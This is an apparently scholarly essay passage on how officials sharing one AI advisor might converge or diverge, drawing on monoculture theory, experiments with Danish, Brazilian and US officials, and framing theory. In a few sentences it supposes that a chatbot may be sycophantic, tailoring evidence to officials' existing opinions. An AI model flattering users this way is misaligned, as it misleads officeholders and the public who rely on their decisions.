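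The best-known objection to a shared hiring algorithm is that an applicant it ranks low will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same. Once one firm has hired the top-ranked applicant, the next firm hires the runner-up, so as many people get jobs as before. To the objection that a single algorithm invites gaming, they answer that under polyculture, where firms use different algorithms, an applicant can pick one firm and game its algorithm, so either arrangement could invite more gaming.

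Neither reply applies to officeholders with vetoes. An applicant needs only one firm to say yes, but a bill needs a yes from everyone with a veto. Sharing an algorithm makes it less likely that some employer will disagree with the rest and hire the applicant, or that some officeholder will disagree and stop the bill. Officeholders also have no fixed number of approvals that would force them to approve different bills. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their reply depends on such a limit in hiring. They note that every film award can go to the same actor, so a shared ranking of actors probably would shut more people out.

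The reply about gaming fails for a similar reason. Under polyculture, gaming one firm's algorithm can be enough to get a job, but a lobbyist who has worked out which arguments sway one officeholder's advisor still has to win over the other officeholders. If they all use the same advisor, the same arguments may work on all of them.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about information stronger. Many judges who make independent mistakes can do better together than one judge of similar skill. They simulated employers choosing among 1,000 applicants using noisy estimates of each applicant's quality. Employers hired better people when each had a separate estimate than when all used one equally noisy estimate. They hired the best people when all used the average of the separate estimates. Hedden and Raghavan give three reasons why the loss from monoculture may be small in practice, and these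 apply to officeholders to different degrees.

Separate judges are never fully independent, since they share a culture and read much the same material. Officeholders' staff already draw on the same newspapers, lobbyists and official statistics, so a shared chatbot reduces their independence less than a comparison with fully independent judges suggests. Using different chatbots may also restore less independence than hoped, because Kim and colleagues found shared mistakes among the most accurate models.

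Market forces are another reason. A firm can profit by hiring good applicants whom the common algorithm overlooks, so firms have an incentive to seek out new information. Officeholders have some incentive too, since an opposition party can win votes by exposing a bad forecast. But a legislator who commissions an independent study pays for it, while everyone the bill would have harmed shares the benefit. The same problem leads Gilligan and Krehbiel's committee to investigate too little.

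The last reason is that a single algorithm can combine many estimates, as the shared average did in the simulation. That worked because the employers' errors were independent. Each error had a standard deviation of 0.5, and averaging ten of them reduces that to about 0.16. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, averaging ten would reduce it only to 0.37, and no number of further estimates would bring it below 0.35. If every model's estimate includes 3 points for other farm income, so does the average. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining estimates is practical, because someone has to produce the separate judgements first. In a legislature, that would mean keeping the independent staff work that the chatbot was supposed to save.

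The condition that the single algorithm be only about as good as each of the many matters a great deal for officeholders, because a shared advisor might be much better than an overworked office. Suppose the senator's staff and the House chair's staff would each wrongly clear a harmful farm bill one time in five, independently. Both would then clear it 4% of the time. A shared advisor protects farmers better than the two staffs if it makes that mistake less than 4% of the time. With three such offices, the threshold falls to 0.8%. If the offices tend to make the same mistakes, the advisor does not need to be that good. Whether monoculture weakens a check therefore depends on the advisor's error rate on the question at hand, which nobody has measured for most policy questions.

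### Trying different policies

Hedden and Raghavan think another version of the information objection is perhaps the most compelling. People who always choose the option with the best record so far can abandon a good one too early. Suppose the better of two job-training schemes has an unlucky start. If everyone sees the same results, everyone switches to the other scheme, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If separate groups see only their own results, some will probably stay with the better scheme long enough to show its worth. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, sharing information makes people more likely to misidentify the better option. State legislatures that all ask one model which scheme has worked best could abandon the better scheme in the same way.

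Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that when people's preferences vary enough, they try enough alternatives without meaning to. Two governors who share all the evidence on training schemes may still choose differently if one cares most about young people and the other about cost. Differences in goals help less within a national government, which usually has one law on a subject at a time.

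*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that if all legal bodies adopt one system, their failures will coincide, even if that system is more accurate than each of the alternatives. The warning draws on Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of two employers competing for applicants. Courts do not compete for cases, so the model's reason for a drop in quality does not apply to them directly. But an appeal is useful partly because the higher court may notice a mistake that the lower court missed. If judges at both levels rely on the same LLM's reading of a statute, the losing party is in the same position as the farmers whose senator and House chair consulted the same forecast. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice and medicine to future work.

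## When elected officials accept evidence

The model of policies and shocks assumed that officeholders believe the estimate they receive. But elected officials often have an opinion before they see the evidence, and may misread or discount an estimate that contradicts it. Researchers have tested this by giving officials in Denmark, Brazil and the United States the same facts and recording how the officials interpreted them.

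### Reading the same table

For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues invited all 2,445 members of Denmark's city councils to take a survey in November 2014, and 954 answered. Danish councils are responsible for schools, roads and care for the elderly, and their members often disagree about whether public bodies or private firms should provide these services. The researchers first measured each councillor's view on that question, and later showed them a small table of invented results for two schools and asked which performed better. In one version, the public school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, while the private school had 47 and 9. The public school had more satisfied parents, but the private school had the higher satisfaction rate, 84% against 77%.

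Some councillors saw the schools labelled "public" and "private", and others saw only "A" and "B". Another set of councillors read similar tables about road maintenance. With neutral labels, 73% to 77% answered correctly, and their views on private provision made no significant difference. With real labels, councillors were right an estimated 84% to 98% of the time when the numbers most strongly supported their opinions, compared with 38% to 61% when the numbers most strongly contradicted them.

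Baekgaard and colleagues expected councillors to accept unwelcome evidence if there was enough of it. They tested this with results for patients recovering from surgery or injury, covering one, three or five types of treatment. The same provider did better on every type, by about the same margin. When that provider was private, the gap in correct answers between the councillors most in favour of private provision and those most against it was 28 points with one type of treatment and 50 points with five. The extra results mainly helped the councillors who liked the conclusion, who went from about 77% correct to 92%. The scores of those who disliked it changed little. The gap also grew when the public provider did better, but that increase could have been due to chance.

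A shared advisor that only supplies more figures may therefore do little to bring officials together. But councillors in the experiment had to work out the rates themselves, whereas a chatbot asked to compare the two schools would normally state them. The survey did not test whether councillors would reject a plain statement that 84% is more than 77%. The figures were also openly fictitious, and councillors lost nothing by answering wrongly. Some may have combined the table with what they already knew about private schools, which is reasonable, although the question asked them to judge from the table alone.

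### Having to defend the answer

Officials have to explain their conclusions to committees, journalists and voters. Among ordinary people, having to justify a judgement often reduces bias, so researchers tested whether it does the same for politicians. They showed 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public the share of users satisfied with each of two providers of care for the elderly, 83.0% for one and 74.7% for the other. Some respondents knew before they saw these figures that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers among people at the two extremes of opinion.

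| | Numbers support their view | Numbers contradict their view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 98% | 44% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 83% | 32% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 81% | 47% | 34 points |

Having to justify their answers widened the gap among councillors and narrowed it among the public, though the narrowing was only marginally statistically significant. Councillors were not being careless, since in a separate test those who had to write a justification spent about a fifth longer looking at the information.

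Experience in office may explain the difference. The requirement had no effect on councillors elected the year before, and it increased bias among those who had served five years or more. The experienced councillors cited the satisfaction figures when the figures supported their position, and otherwise turned to other matters, such as fairness or staff training. The researchers had not designed the experiment to compare new and experienced councillors, so experience is only a plausible explanation. Both Danish results come from surveys of the same councils in late 2014, so neither independently confirms the other.

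This matters for checks on power because officeholders who can block a decision usually have to defend their choice in public. Two rivals who privately accept the same estimate might interpret it differently once each has to use it to defend a position.

### How far officials move

Brazilian officials were more willing to change their minds. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments across 2,150 municipalities with the help of a national association of local governments. The first involved 764 officials, mostly mayors. Each official estimated how much an early childhood development programme would raise children's test scores in his or her own municipality, then learned the result of one randomly chosen study and estimated again.

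Hjort and colleagues measured how far each official moved from their old estimate towards the study's result, the same quantity as *w* in the sycophancy calculation. On average, officials moved about one third of the way. If one mayor expects an effect of 0.2 and another expects 0.6, on the scale researchers use for test scores, then after seeing the same study their estimates would be about 0.27 apart instead of 0.4, so most of their disagreement remains. Officials gave a second study less weight than the first.

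Officials varied a good deal around that average. About 28% did not move, 43% moved part of the way, and the rest overshot the study's result or moved away from it. Some of this variation is rounding, since officials could report beliefs only in steps of 0.1. But because officials respond differently, shared evidence can also widen disagreement. If two mayors expect 0.4 and 0.6, the study finds 0.1, and only the first mayor responds, the gap between them grows.

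Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials resisted results that contradicted their earlier estimates. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but by much less than statistical theory recommends. The Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one, so under a standard model officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their own opinions. They gave it only 1.8 times as much.

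Which study an official saw also made a large difference. Those who read the small Jamaican study ended with an average estimate of 0.51, compared with 0.35 for those who read the large American one. This 0.16 gap is nearly three quarters of the standard deviation of officials' beliefs before the experiment. If every mayor asked the same chatbot and it always cited the Jamaican study, their estimates would move closer together and the average would rise. Always citing the American study would also bring their estimates closer together, but around a lower average.

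### From belief to policy

The second Brazilian experiment tested whether mayors act on what they learn. At a 2016 convention for incoming mayors, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described studies in which such letters had increased payment, and gave the mayors a short printed summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities.

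In the comparison group, 32% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation raised use by only about 4 points.

The session also changed officials' beliefs. It had stressed an estimate that letters raise tax payments by 12%. Over a year later, the guesses of officials whose mayors had not attended were on average 7 points away from that figure, and attendance reduced this gap by 1.4 points. Tax officials back home, who had not attended, also moved closer to 12%. This is direct evidence that different governments' beliefs can become more similar after they hear the same number.

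Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly because they were cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial, so few mayors had a political reason to reject them. The mayors may also have acted because the session reminded them that the letters existed, rather than because the studies persuaded them.

Legislators in the United States responded in a similar way to briefings on low-conflict bills. For *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in a Southern state. He wrote one-page reports on 16 bills and, for each of 76 legislators, randomly chose four to explain in person. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others, or about one extra cosponsor for every twenty briefings. One typical bill would have stopped extra military-training courses from using up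 a student's state scholarship. Hardly anyone objected to its purpose, but it failed because it cost money.

The briefings could also reduce support. One bill contained a drafting error, which Zelizer pointed out. Legislators who heard about the error were 16 points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This is only one bill, and Zelizer picked it out afterwards, but it suggests that legislators were responding to what the briefings said and not only to the attention they received.

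The extra support came mostly from legislators already inclined to give it. Zelizer measured this inclination by how often each legislator had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. The briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7% among legislators who had an average amount in common with the sponsor by this measure, but made almost no difference among those who had little in common. He concluded that information "caused polarization" because it helped legislators act on leanings they already had.

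The unpersuaded legislators may still have accepted the facts, because Zelizer measured cosponsorship, which is a policy position, and not beliefs. A legislator who cares mainly about the state budget could have accepted every figure in the scholarship report and still refused to cosponsor, as the model with separate goals would predict. The same briefing can therefore make legislators' beliefs more alike while their positions move further apart.

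Another experiment by Zelizer had the opposite effect on positions. A bipartisan group of first-term legislators discussed randomly selected bills together. Legislators normally supported a bill from the other party less than the sponsor's own party colleagues did, even when their voting records were equally close to the sponsor's. Discussion nearly closed this gap, and cosponsorship rose most among legislators from the party opposite the sponsor's. Zelizer was unsure why, but the result suggests that officials who examine the same information together may respond differently from those who each receive it alone, as officials usually do when they consult a chatbot.

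### Who supplies the facts

Officials also care who gives them the information. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, repeated the veterans' briefings the following year, with a legislative staffer briefing some legislators and a citizen advocate giving others the same information. The staffer raised support by about 4 points after adjustment for differences between the bills. The advocate had no detectable effect, even though he was a disabled veteran with good connections in the legislature. In three further experiments in a Northern legislature, lobbyists for colleges emailed policy information to legislators and also had no detectable effect. Those three are weaker tests because they measured support by whether legislators posted about the issue on Twitter, and in one of them no legislator did.

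If officials think of a chatbot as a neutral staffer, they may accept its facts more readily than a lobbyist's, but none of these experiments tested that. The closest evidence comes from Dutch studies in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or human experts, along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the experts. They did follow a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that is often negatively stereotyped, whichever source it came from. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with civil servants soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. Officials may therefore accept advice from a machine about as selectively as advice from a person, though those who are alert to this danger may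 be less prone to it.

Officials also pass facts to one another. In the legislature Zelizer studied, members shared offices, so he could see whether briefing one changed what the other did. In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a Niskanen Center podcast episode, he put the effect on the officemate at about 60% of the effect on the briefed member. His earlier dissertation put it at nearly 80% and found it only for bills that reached the floor, where the officemate would soon have to vote. In the same way, legislators who never use a chatbot could pick up its answers from colleagues who do.

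### Contested and technical questions

Officials may resist evidence on contested issues and accept it on technical ones, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that. The Danish councillors were judging private provision, which divides their parties, while the Brazilian mayors were considering reminder letters and the American legislators were considering help for veterans.

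| | Issue | Form of the evidence | Who supplied it | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baekgaard and colleagues | Private provision of public services | Raw counts, to be turned into rates | An academic survey | Correct reading of a table |
| Hjort and colleagues, first experiment | Programmes for young children | One study's stated result | Researchers at mayors' conferences | Belief about a policy's effect |
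| Hjort and colleagues, second experiment | Tax reminder letters | Several studies, explained in person | Mayors' own association and universities | Beliefs and adoption |
| Zelizer | Bills to help veterans | One-page report and a talk | A legislative group's intern | Cosponsorship and votes |

Any of these differences might account for the results. The Brazilian officials may have learned more because someone told them what a study had found, while the Danes had to work out the findings themselves. Brazilian mayors might also have resisted a study of private schools if they had been shown one.

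Comparisons within a single study are more useful. Baekgaard and colleagues chose road maintenance as a less political subject than schools, but councillors' views also affected how they read the tables about roads, significantly so when the private firm did better. Members of the public showed no such bias about roads. The words "public" and "private" changed how councillors read the tables, and with neutral labels the bias disappeared on both subjects. Officials can therefore divide over a technical question once they can tell which side a fact helps. They will usually be able to tell when a chatbot answers questions about real policies, since they know which party proposed a bill and who will provide a service.

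Shared facts will probably align officials most when they have no settled position and can't tell which side the facts favour. Zelizer's results only partly fit this, because even on bills with little conflict, the briefings mainly influenced legislators who already leaned towards the sponsor. On the podcast, he warned against applying his results to contested or prominent issues, where he would expect legislators to be better informed already and to rely less on one another. A direct test would give the same officials evidence on both contested and technical questions, from the same source and in the same form, and measure how far apart their beliefs were before and after.

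None of these experiments gave officials a briefing written by AI. Unlike an intern, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions at any hour. If it is also sycophantic, officials who seem to accept its evidence readily may be accepting evidence it has tailored to their opinions.

Much of legislators' work concerns questions on which they have no settled view. The political scientist Christian Fong said on the Niskanen Center podcast that most votes in Congress concern technical matters without clear ideological answers, such as a bill to reduce the number of animals caught unintentionally in drifting fishing nets. Fong measured the effect of a member gaining expertise by joining a committee in the middle of a term. Colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills then voted with him or her about four more times in the session on the committee's subjects. They had already voted together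 73% of the time, so the change removed a fair share of their remaining disagreement. If a chatbot took over part of the expert colleague's role, members of both parties could get guidance on fishing nets from the same source, whereas today they mostly ask different colleagues.

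## How shared frames and option lists can align positions

A briefing on a bill estimates what the bill would do, but it also puts some considerations before others and lists only some of the options. The order of considerations or the list of options can lead two officeholders to the same position even when their goals differ and neither has changed a belief.

### Evaluations and weights

Political scientists who study framing often treat a person's attitude to a policy as a sum, much like the scores for the housing bill in the first section. Dennis Chong and James Druckman used this version in 2007:

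attitude = (evaluation₁ × weight₁) + (evaluation₂ × weight₂) + …

Each bracket covers one consideration, and the evaluation is how good or bad the person thinks the policy is on that consideration. New evidence changes evaluations, whereas on this account a frame changes only the weights.

Two imaginary officeholders, Senator Ames and Representative Boyd, are considering a bill that would let the police search phone records more freely. Both expect it to improve security and harm privacy. Ames rates it +4 on security and −2 on privacy, and gives security a weight of 0.7 and privacy 0.3. His attitude is (0.7 × 4) − (0.3 × 2) = +2.2, so he supports the bill. Boyd rates it +2 on security and −4 on privacy, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Her attitude is (0.3 × 2) − (0.7 × 4) = −2.2, so she opposes it.

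Both then ask a chatbot for a briefing, which opens with recent attacks and reaches privacy in the last paragraph. If Boyd comes to share Ames's weights, her attitude becomes 1.4 − 1.2 = +0.2 and she switches to supporting the bill. Her ratings stay the same, so she still gives the bill half as much credit on security as Ames does and twice as much blame on privacy.

The result depends on which weights they end up sharing:

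| Weight both give security | Ames | Boyd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 | Both oppose |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 | They disagree |
| 0.7 | +2.2 | +0.2 | Both support |

In every row the gap between them is 2, down from 4.4 when each used their own weights. Both support the bill if security's weight is above two thirds, and both oppose it if the weight is below one third. Without changing their ratings, the two could therefore give the bill two votes, one or none, depending on how much the briefing emphasizes security.

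The assumption that Boyd adopts the new weights completely is a strong one. She switches her vote only if security's weight rises above two thirds, about 92% of the way from 0.3 to 0.7. The Brazilian officials who read a study of childhood programmes moved their estimates about a third of the way towards its result. If Boyd's weights moved by the same fraction, her attitude would be −1.4 and she would still vote no. A frame that shifts weights modestly will mostly change the votes of officeholders who were nearly undecided.

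A frame also doesn't have to make weights more alike. Suppose the briefing adds 0.2 to the weight Ames and Boyd each give security. Ames goes from +2.2 to +3.4 and Boyd from −2.2 to −1.0, so both shift by the same amount and the gap stays at 4.4.

Evaluations also limit how far a frame can shift a position. Suppose Boyd thinks the new powers would bury investigators in useless records, and rates the bill −1 on security. With Ames's weights, her attitude is −0.7 − 1.2 = −1.9. No weights would make her support the bill, because she rates it negatively on both counts. If the advisor persuaded her that the bill would help security, raising that rating to +2, but left her weights alone, she would still oppose it at −2.2. With both changes, she would support it at +0.2. An advisor's answer usually includes both facts and emphasis, so it can change someone's position even when neither would alone.

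### When the same frame divides people

When two people weight considerations the same way, the gap between their positions is the weighted average of the differences in their ratings. A frame therefore narrows the gap if it stresses considerations they rate alike and widens it if it stresses ones they rate differently.

Suppose a bill would pay for children to attend religious schools. Two legislators expect it to leave public spending unchanged, so both rate it 0 on cost. One welcomes more religious teaching and rates the bill +4 on religion, while the other objects and rates it −4. If both give religion a weight of 0.3, their attitudes toward the bill are +1.2 and −1.2, a gap of 2.4. If a briefing from their shared advisor emphasizes religion and raises its weight to 0.7 for both, their attitudes become +2.8 and −2.8, a gap of 5.6. The briefing widens their disagreement even though their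 weights match before and after it.

Politicians use this effect on purpose. The political scientist William Riker called the art of introducing a new dimension into a dispute to change who agrees with whom "heresthetics". Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, point out that someone who can change which dimensions seem important can win support in a legislature, in a committee or among voters. They also cite research on American voting between 1960 and 2000, when race and related social issues displaced class as the main division between the parties. Over those years, several mostly Democratic states became Republican and several Republican states became Democratic.

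### Rewording and emphasis

The briefing on phone records stresses one consideration over another. Other frames state the same fact in different words, as when one report says that 95% of people have jobs and another that 5% are unemployed. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls the first kind "emphasis" frames and the second "equivalency" frames. Equivalency frames fit the formula less well because the consideration is employment in both reports, so there is nothing to reweight. Their effect seems to come from the positive or negative tone of the words, often without the reader noticing.

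The best-known equivalency frame comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The cautious programme would save 200 people for certain. The risky one had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this description, 72% chose the cautious programme. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the cautious one, and 78% chose the risky one.

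Shared wording can increase agreement even when the facts are identical. On these figures, two people choosing independently will pick the same programme about 38% of the time if one reads the "saved" version and the other reads the "die" version. They will agree about 60% of the time if both read "saved", and about 66% if both read "die".

Officeholders would seldom face such a choice without party names attached to the options. Druckman repeated the disease experiment with students and, for some of them, replaced "Program A" and "Program B" with party labels. The table shows the share who chose the cautious programme.

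| Label on the cautious programme | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| No party | 68% | 24% |
| The student's own party | 74% | 59% |
| The opposing party | 29% | 18% |

The wording changed the result by 44 points without party labels but by 15 points or less with them, and party then made a much bigger difference. If these averages hold for both parties, about 74% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans would choose the cautious programme after reading the same "saved" version, in which it is labelled as the Democrats' programme. Reading the same wording therefore does little to align partisans who can see whose proposal it is. But an aide who asks a chatbot for options may get a list without party names, and the wording could then have a larger effect.

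Equivalency effects also tend to disappear when people have to explain their choice. As the previous section described, Danish councillors who had to justify an answer relied more on their existing opinions. If officeholders in general react this way, having to defend a decision in public will make shared wording influence them less, but they will also interpret the facts less accurately.

### Emphasis as advice

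In experiments on emphasis frames by Nelson, Oxley and their colleagues, people who read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally thought deliberately about whether free speech or public safety mattered more, and the frame affected that judgement. Druckman argues that the evidence doesn't support the view, held by some researchers, that frames work by making certain ideas easier to recall. Frames would be a powerful way to align officeholders if they did work that way, with people simply absorbing whichever consideration they had heard most recently.

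People who judge a frame may reject it because they distrust its source. Druckman had people read an article about a Klan rally that stressed either free speech or public safety. Those who believed the article came from the *New York Times* rated their tolerance of the rally at 4.22 out of 7 after the free-speech version and 2.56 after the public-safety version. Those who believed it came from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, gave almost the same rating after either version, 3.29 and 3.35. Each group had about 18 people, and the difference between the newspapers was only marginally significant. Still, the pattern suggests that a chatbot's emphasis will align officeholders only if they all trust its judgment of what matters. If Boyd trusts the chatbot on policing and Ames doesn't, its emphasis will shift only Boyd's position.

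People also resist a frame when they see the opposing one. Sniderman and Theriault, whose work Druckman reviews, told some survey respondents that a rally by an extremist group raised a question of free speech, told others that it raised a risk of violence, and gave a third group both statements. Each statement alone moved opinion toward its side. People who read both relied on their general principles, so those who usually put freedom before order supported the rally. This suggests that a shared advisor that gives Ames and Boyd strong arguments about both security and privacy could leave their positions as far apart as before.

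Druckman doubts that people often hear both sides equally. One frame can gain a lasting advantage because an authoritative body has adopted it. In its campaign finance ruling *Buckley v. Valeo*, the US Supreme Court treated spending limits as a question of free speech, and reformers have since found it hard to present the issue as one of corruption. A model that many officeholders consult could give one frame a similar advantage on many issues, most of which would attract far less notice than a Supreme Court ruling.

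It is unclear whether political knowledge protects people from the influence of frames. In some surveys, frames shifted the opinions of less informed respondents most, perhaps because they had no frame of their own. In an experiment on welfare policy, frames had the most effect on the people who were most familiar with the arguments. The researchers suggested that a frame can only change how much weight people give to considerations they already have in memory. Officeholders know more than most people, so the surveys imply that frames should affect them less than the public, while the welfare experiment implies the opposite. Experiments on officeholders themselves, which the next section covers, are the only way to find out.

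### Option lists

An advisor can also align choices without touching weights, simply by leaving options out. Suppose the existing law on phone records is slow for investigators and has few safeguards, so Ames and Boyd both want to replace it. There are three possible replacements:

- (a) broad powers to search records
- (b) the same powers, but only with a judge's warrant
- (c) powers over foreign suspects only

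Ames ranks them a, b, c. Boyd ranks them c, b, a. Both put the existing law last.

If Ames and Boyd know of all three options, a, b and c, Ames asks for a and Boyd asks for c. Suppose each asks the same chatbot what could be done, and the answer mentions only b and keeping the existing law. Both choose b. Their votes match but their rankings are as opposed as before, so matching votes don't prove that they want the same things. To find out whether the chatbot had changed what they want, a researcher would have to ask each of them to rank the three options and the existing law.

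If the advisor mentioned only a and the existing law, both would choose a, the replacement Boyd likes least. If it mentioned only c, both would choose c. Any of the three could win the consent of both, depending on which one the advisor put forward. In the earlier farm example, the senator accepted a bad bill because she believed a false estimate. Boyd, who believes nothing false, accepts a because it really is better than the existing law and she doesn't know she could hold out for c. Her veto still protects her against anything worse than the existing law, but she can't use it to bargain for an option she has never thought of.

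The effect disappears if Boyd thinks of c herself, as she would if she specialised in privacy law. Option lists should therefore matter most on the many technical subjects where an officeholder has little knowledge and no specialist on staff. Consulting a second model may not help much, since different models often produce the same common ideas.

A list can also act as a frame. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, imagine a buyer choosing among three cars. One is fast and big, one is fast and environmentally friendly, and one is big and environmentally friendly. When offered two cars, he considers only the qualities in which they differ. He puts speed before size, so he chooses the fast, friendly car over the big, friendly one. He puts the environment before speed, so he chooses the big, friendly car over the fast, big one. He puts size before the environment,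 so he chooses the fast, big car over the fast, friendly one. His choices form a cycle, so if he sees the cars one at a time and keeps the winner of each comparison, he always ends up with the last one.

Dietrich and List offer this as a thought experiment, and few officeholders are likely to be that inconsistent. But it is easy to imagine politicians attending only to the differences between options. If every option on a list involves storing phone records for five years, the storage period can't help anyone choose among them, and an officeholder may stop weighing it. Two rivals working from that list could then argue about warrants without ever discussing how long the records are kept.

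An option's position on the list can also matter. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, allow a person's reasons to include features of the choice situation, such as an option being in the middle of a list, as well as features of the options themselves. If Ames and Boyd both like to appear moderate, each may pick the middle option, and the advisor's choice of extremes then determines what counts as moderate for both.

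### Whether a change of weights is a change of preference

Missing options are easy to classify because the two rankings never change. Frames are harder. After reading the briefing, Boyd supports a bill she opposed the day before, and people disagree about whether her preferences have changed.

In the standard theory of rational choice, a person has fixed preferences about complete outcomes. Under this theory, Boyd can rationally change her mind about a bill only if she learns something about its effects. She has learned nothing, so a defender of the theory has to treat her switch as a mistake or find information hidden in the briefing.

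Dietrich and List propose instead that a person's preferences depend on which reasons currently motivate that person, and on a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of reasons. The motivating reasons can change while the weighing relation stays the same. In one of their examples, there are two possible reasons to prefer a health system: it covers everyone, which has a weight of 2, or it is cheap for the person choosing, which has a weight of 1. Someone motivated by both reasons prefers a universal but expensive system, which scores 2, to a cheap one that isn't universal, which scores 1. If universal coverage stops motivating that person, the scores become 0 and 1 and the preference reverses, even though the weights haven't changed.

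If the chatbot leaves privacy out of Boyd's briefing and she stops considering it, only the +0.6 for security remains, and she supports the bill. On Dietrich and List's account, her preference about the bill has changed, but the way she weighs reasons (her weighing relation) has not. If the chatbot mentions privacy and persuades her to give it a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.7, it has changed the weighing relation itself. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change that relation.

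They also ask what it takes for a reason to motivate someone. It may be enough to have the concept, or the person may need to understand it vividly or be paying attention to it at the time. They describe a policy maker who knows in the abstract that invading an oil-producing country means war, but doesn't grasp what war involves, and so thinks only of cheap oil. A shared advisor could affect the first condition by drawing a distinction, the second by describing consequences concretely, and the third by what it puts first. Boyd has cared about privacy for years, so she already has the concept and understands what is at stake. But a briefing can still change whether she is paying attention to privacy when she judges the bill.

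Defenders of the standard theory can answer that a frame does carry information. If an adviser with a good record emphasises security, Boyd may reasonably infer that security matters most in this bill. Druckman's newspaper experiment fits this reading, and he concludes that framing can sometimes resemble competent learning. He defines a preference as a ranking, so by his definition Boyd's preference has changed. But it changed because she took a relevant consideration into account, which he does not consider incompetent. He applies that label only to equivalency frame effects, where someone supports a programme described as leaving 95% employed but opposes the same programme described as leaving 5% unemployed.

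This defence holds only if the adviser has a good reason for the emphasis. A human expert who opens with security has probably judged that it matters most, but a chatbot may do so because of how an aide worded the question or because most text about such bills begins that way. Boyd would then be drawing conclusions from uninformative emphasis. If other officeholders read the same emphasis the same way, they would all make the same mistake, much like the senator and the House chair who trusted one farm forecast.

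Dietrich and List argue that some preference changes come from information, but not all. They note that reasons can lose their force as well as gain it. Someone who grows rich may stop caring how policies affect the poor while remembering everything about being poor. Learning doesn't explain this change, because a rational learner does not unlearn. Dietrich and List also consider an alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he knows the wine will tempt him once he is inside. He expects his wants to change even though he will have learned nothing new. An officeholder might refuse to read a lobbyist's briefing for the same reason.

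Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, finds two weaknesses in Dietrich and List's theory. To explain equivalency frames, it has to treat "95% have jobs" and "5% are unemployed" as different properties, although every outcome with one has the other. The outcome alone then no longer determines which properties a person is responding to. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) does allow properties to differ only in their description, so the theory can accommodate such frames, but this doesn't explain why one wording works better than another. Schwarz also objects that Dietrich and List never say independently what makes a property count. If someone prefers coffee to tea and the coffee comes in red cups, the theory could treat the colour of the cup as the motivating property and still predict the choice correctly.

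Dietrich and List respond to a similar worry by arguing that their theory becomes testable once a researcher commits in advance to a link between situations and reasons. In Boyd's case, that could mean recording which considerations she mentions after each kind of briefing and using them to predict her vote. Without such a record, saying that privacy stopped motivating her would only restate that she switched.

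Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, argues that it is sometimes rational to let frames affect decisions. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, object that Bermúdez confuses preferences about outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes. That distinction fits Boyd. She wants more security and more privacy both before and after the briefing, so her preferences about aspects haven't changed. But her preference about the bill, which would increase one and reduce the other, has reversed.

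A change of this kind also may not reach a person's wider loyalties. In *Framing and Voting*, Berk (2024) gave people in Germany arguments for or against policies such as a yearly tax of 0.5% on fortunes above €20 million. The argument for the tax stressed inequality, and the argument against it stressed the risk that the wealthy would move their money abroad. The arguments moved attitudes to the policies moderately but had no detectable effect on how likely people were to vote for a party that took the same side. Ordinary voters can evidently weigh an issue differently and keep their party, and officeholders have more reason to stay with their party because their careers depend on it.

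Which description is right affects how easily someone could restore Boyd's opposition, but not whether her veto works on a single bill, since her vote counts the same either way. If privacy has only slipped from her attention, a colleague's reminder before the vote should bring her back to −2.2. But if a year of briefings has lowered the weight she gives privacy, she will agree after the reminder that privacy matters and still vote for the bill.

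## Framing experiments with elected officials

Political scientists usually use "elite framing" to mean politicians framing issues for citizens. Much of this research assumes that politicians choose frames strategically and pays little attention to whether frames also influence them. When officeholders use a shared AI advisor, the advisor chooses the wording and emphasis of what they read. A few researchers have run experiments on how elected officials respond to issues that someone else has framed.

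### The size of framing effects among citizens

Studies of the public give a scale for judging the results on officials. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on a total of 64,083 citizens. They measured each effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If legislators rate the housing bill from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation is 2.5 points, a *d* of 0.4 means that a frame moves the average rating by one point.

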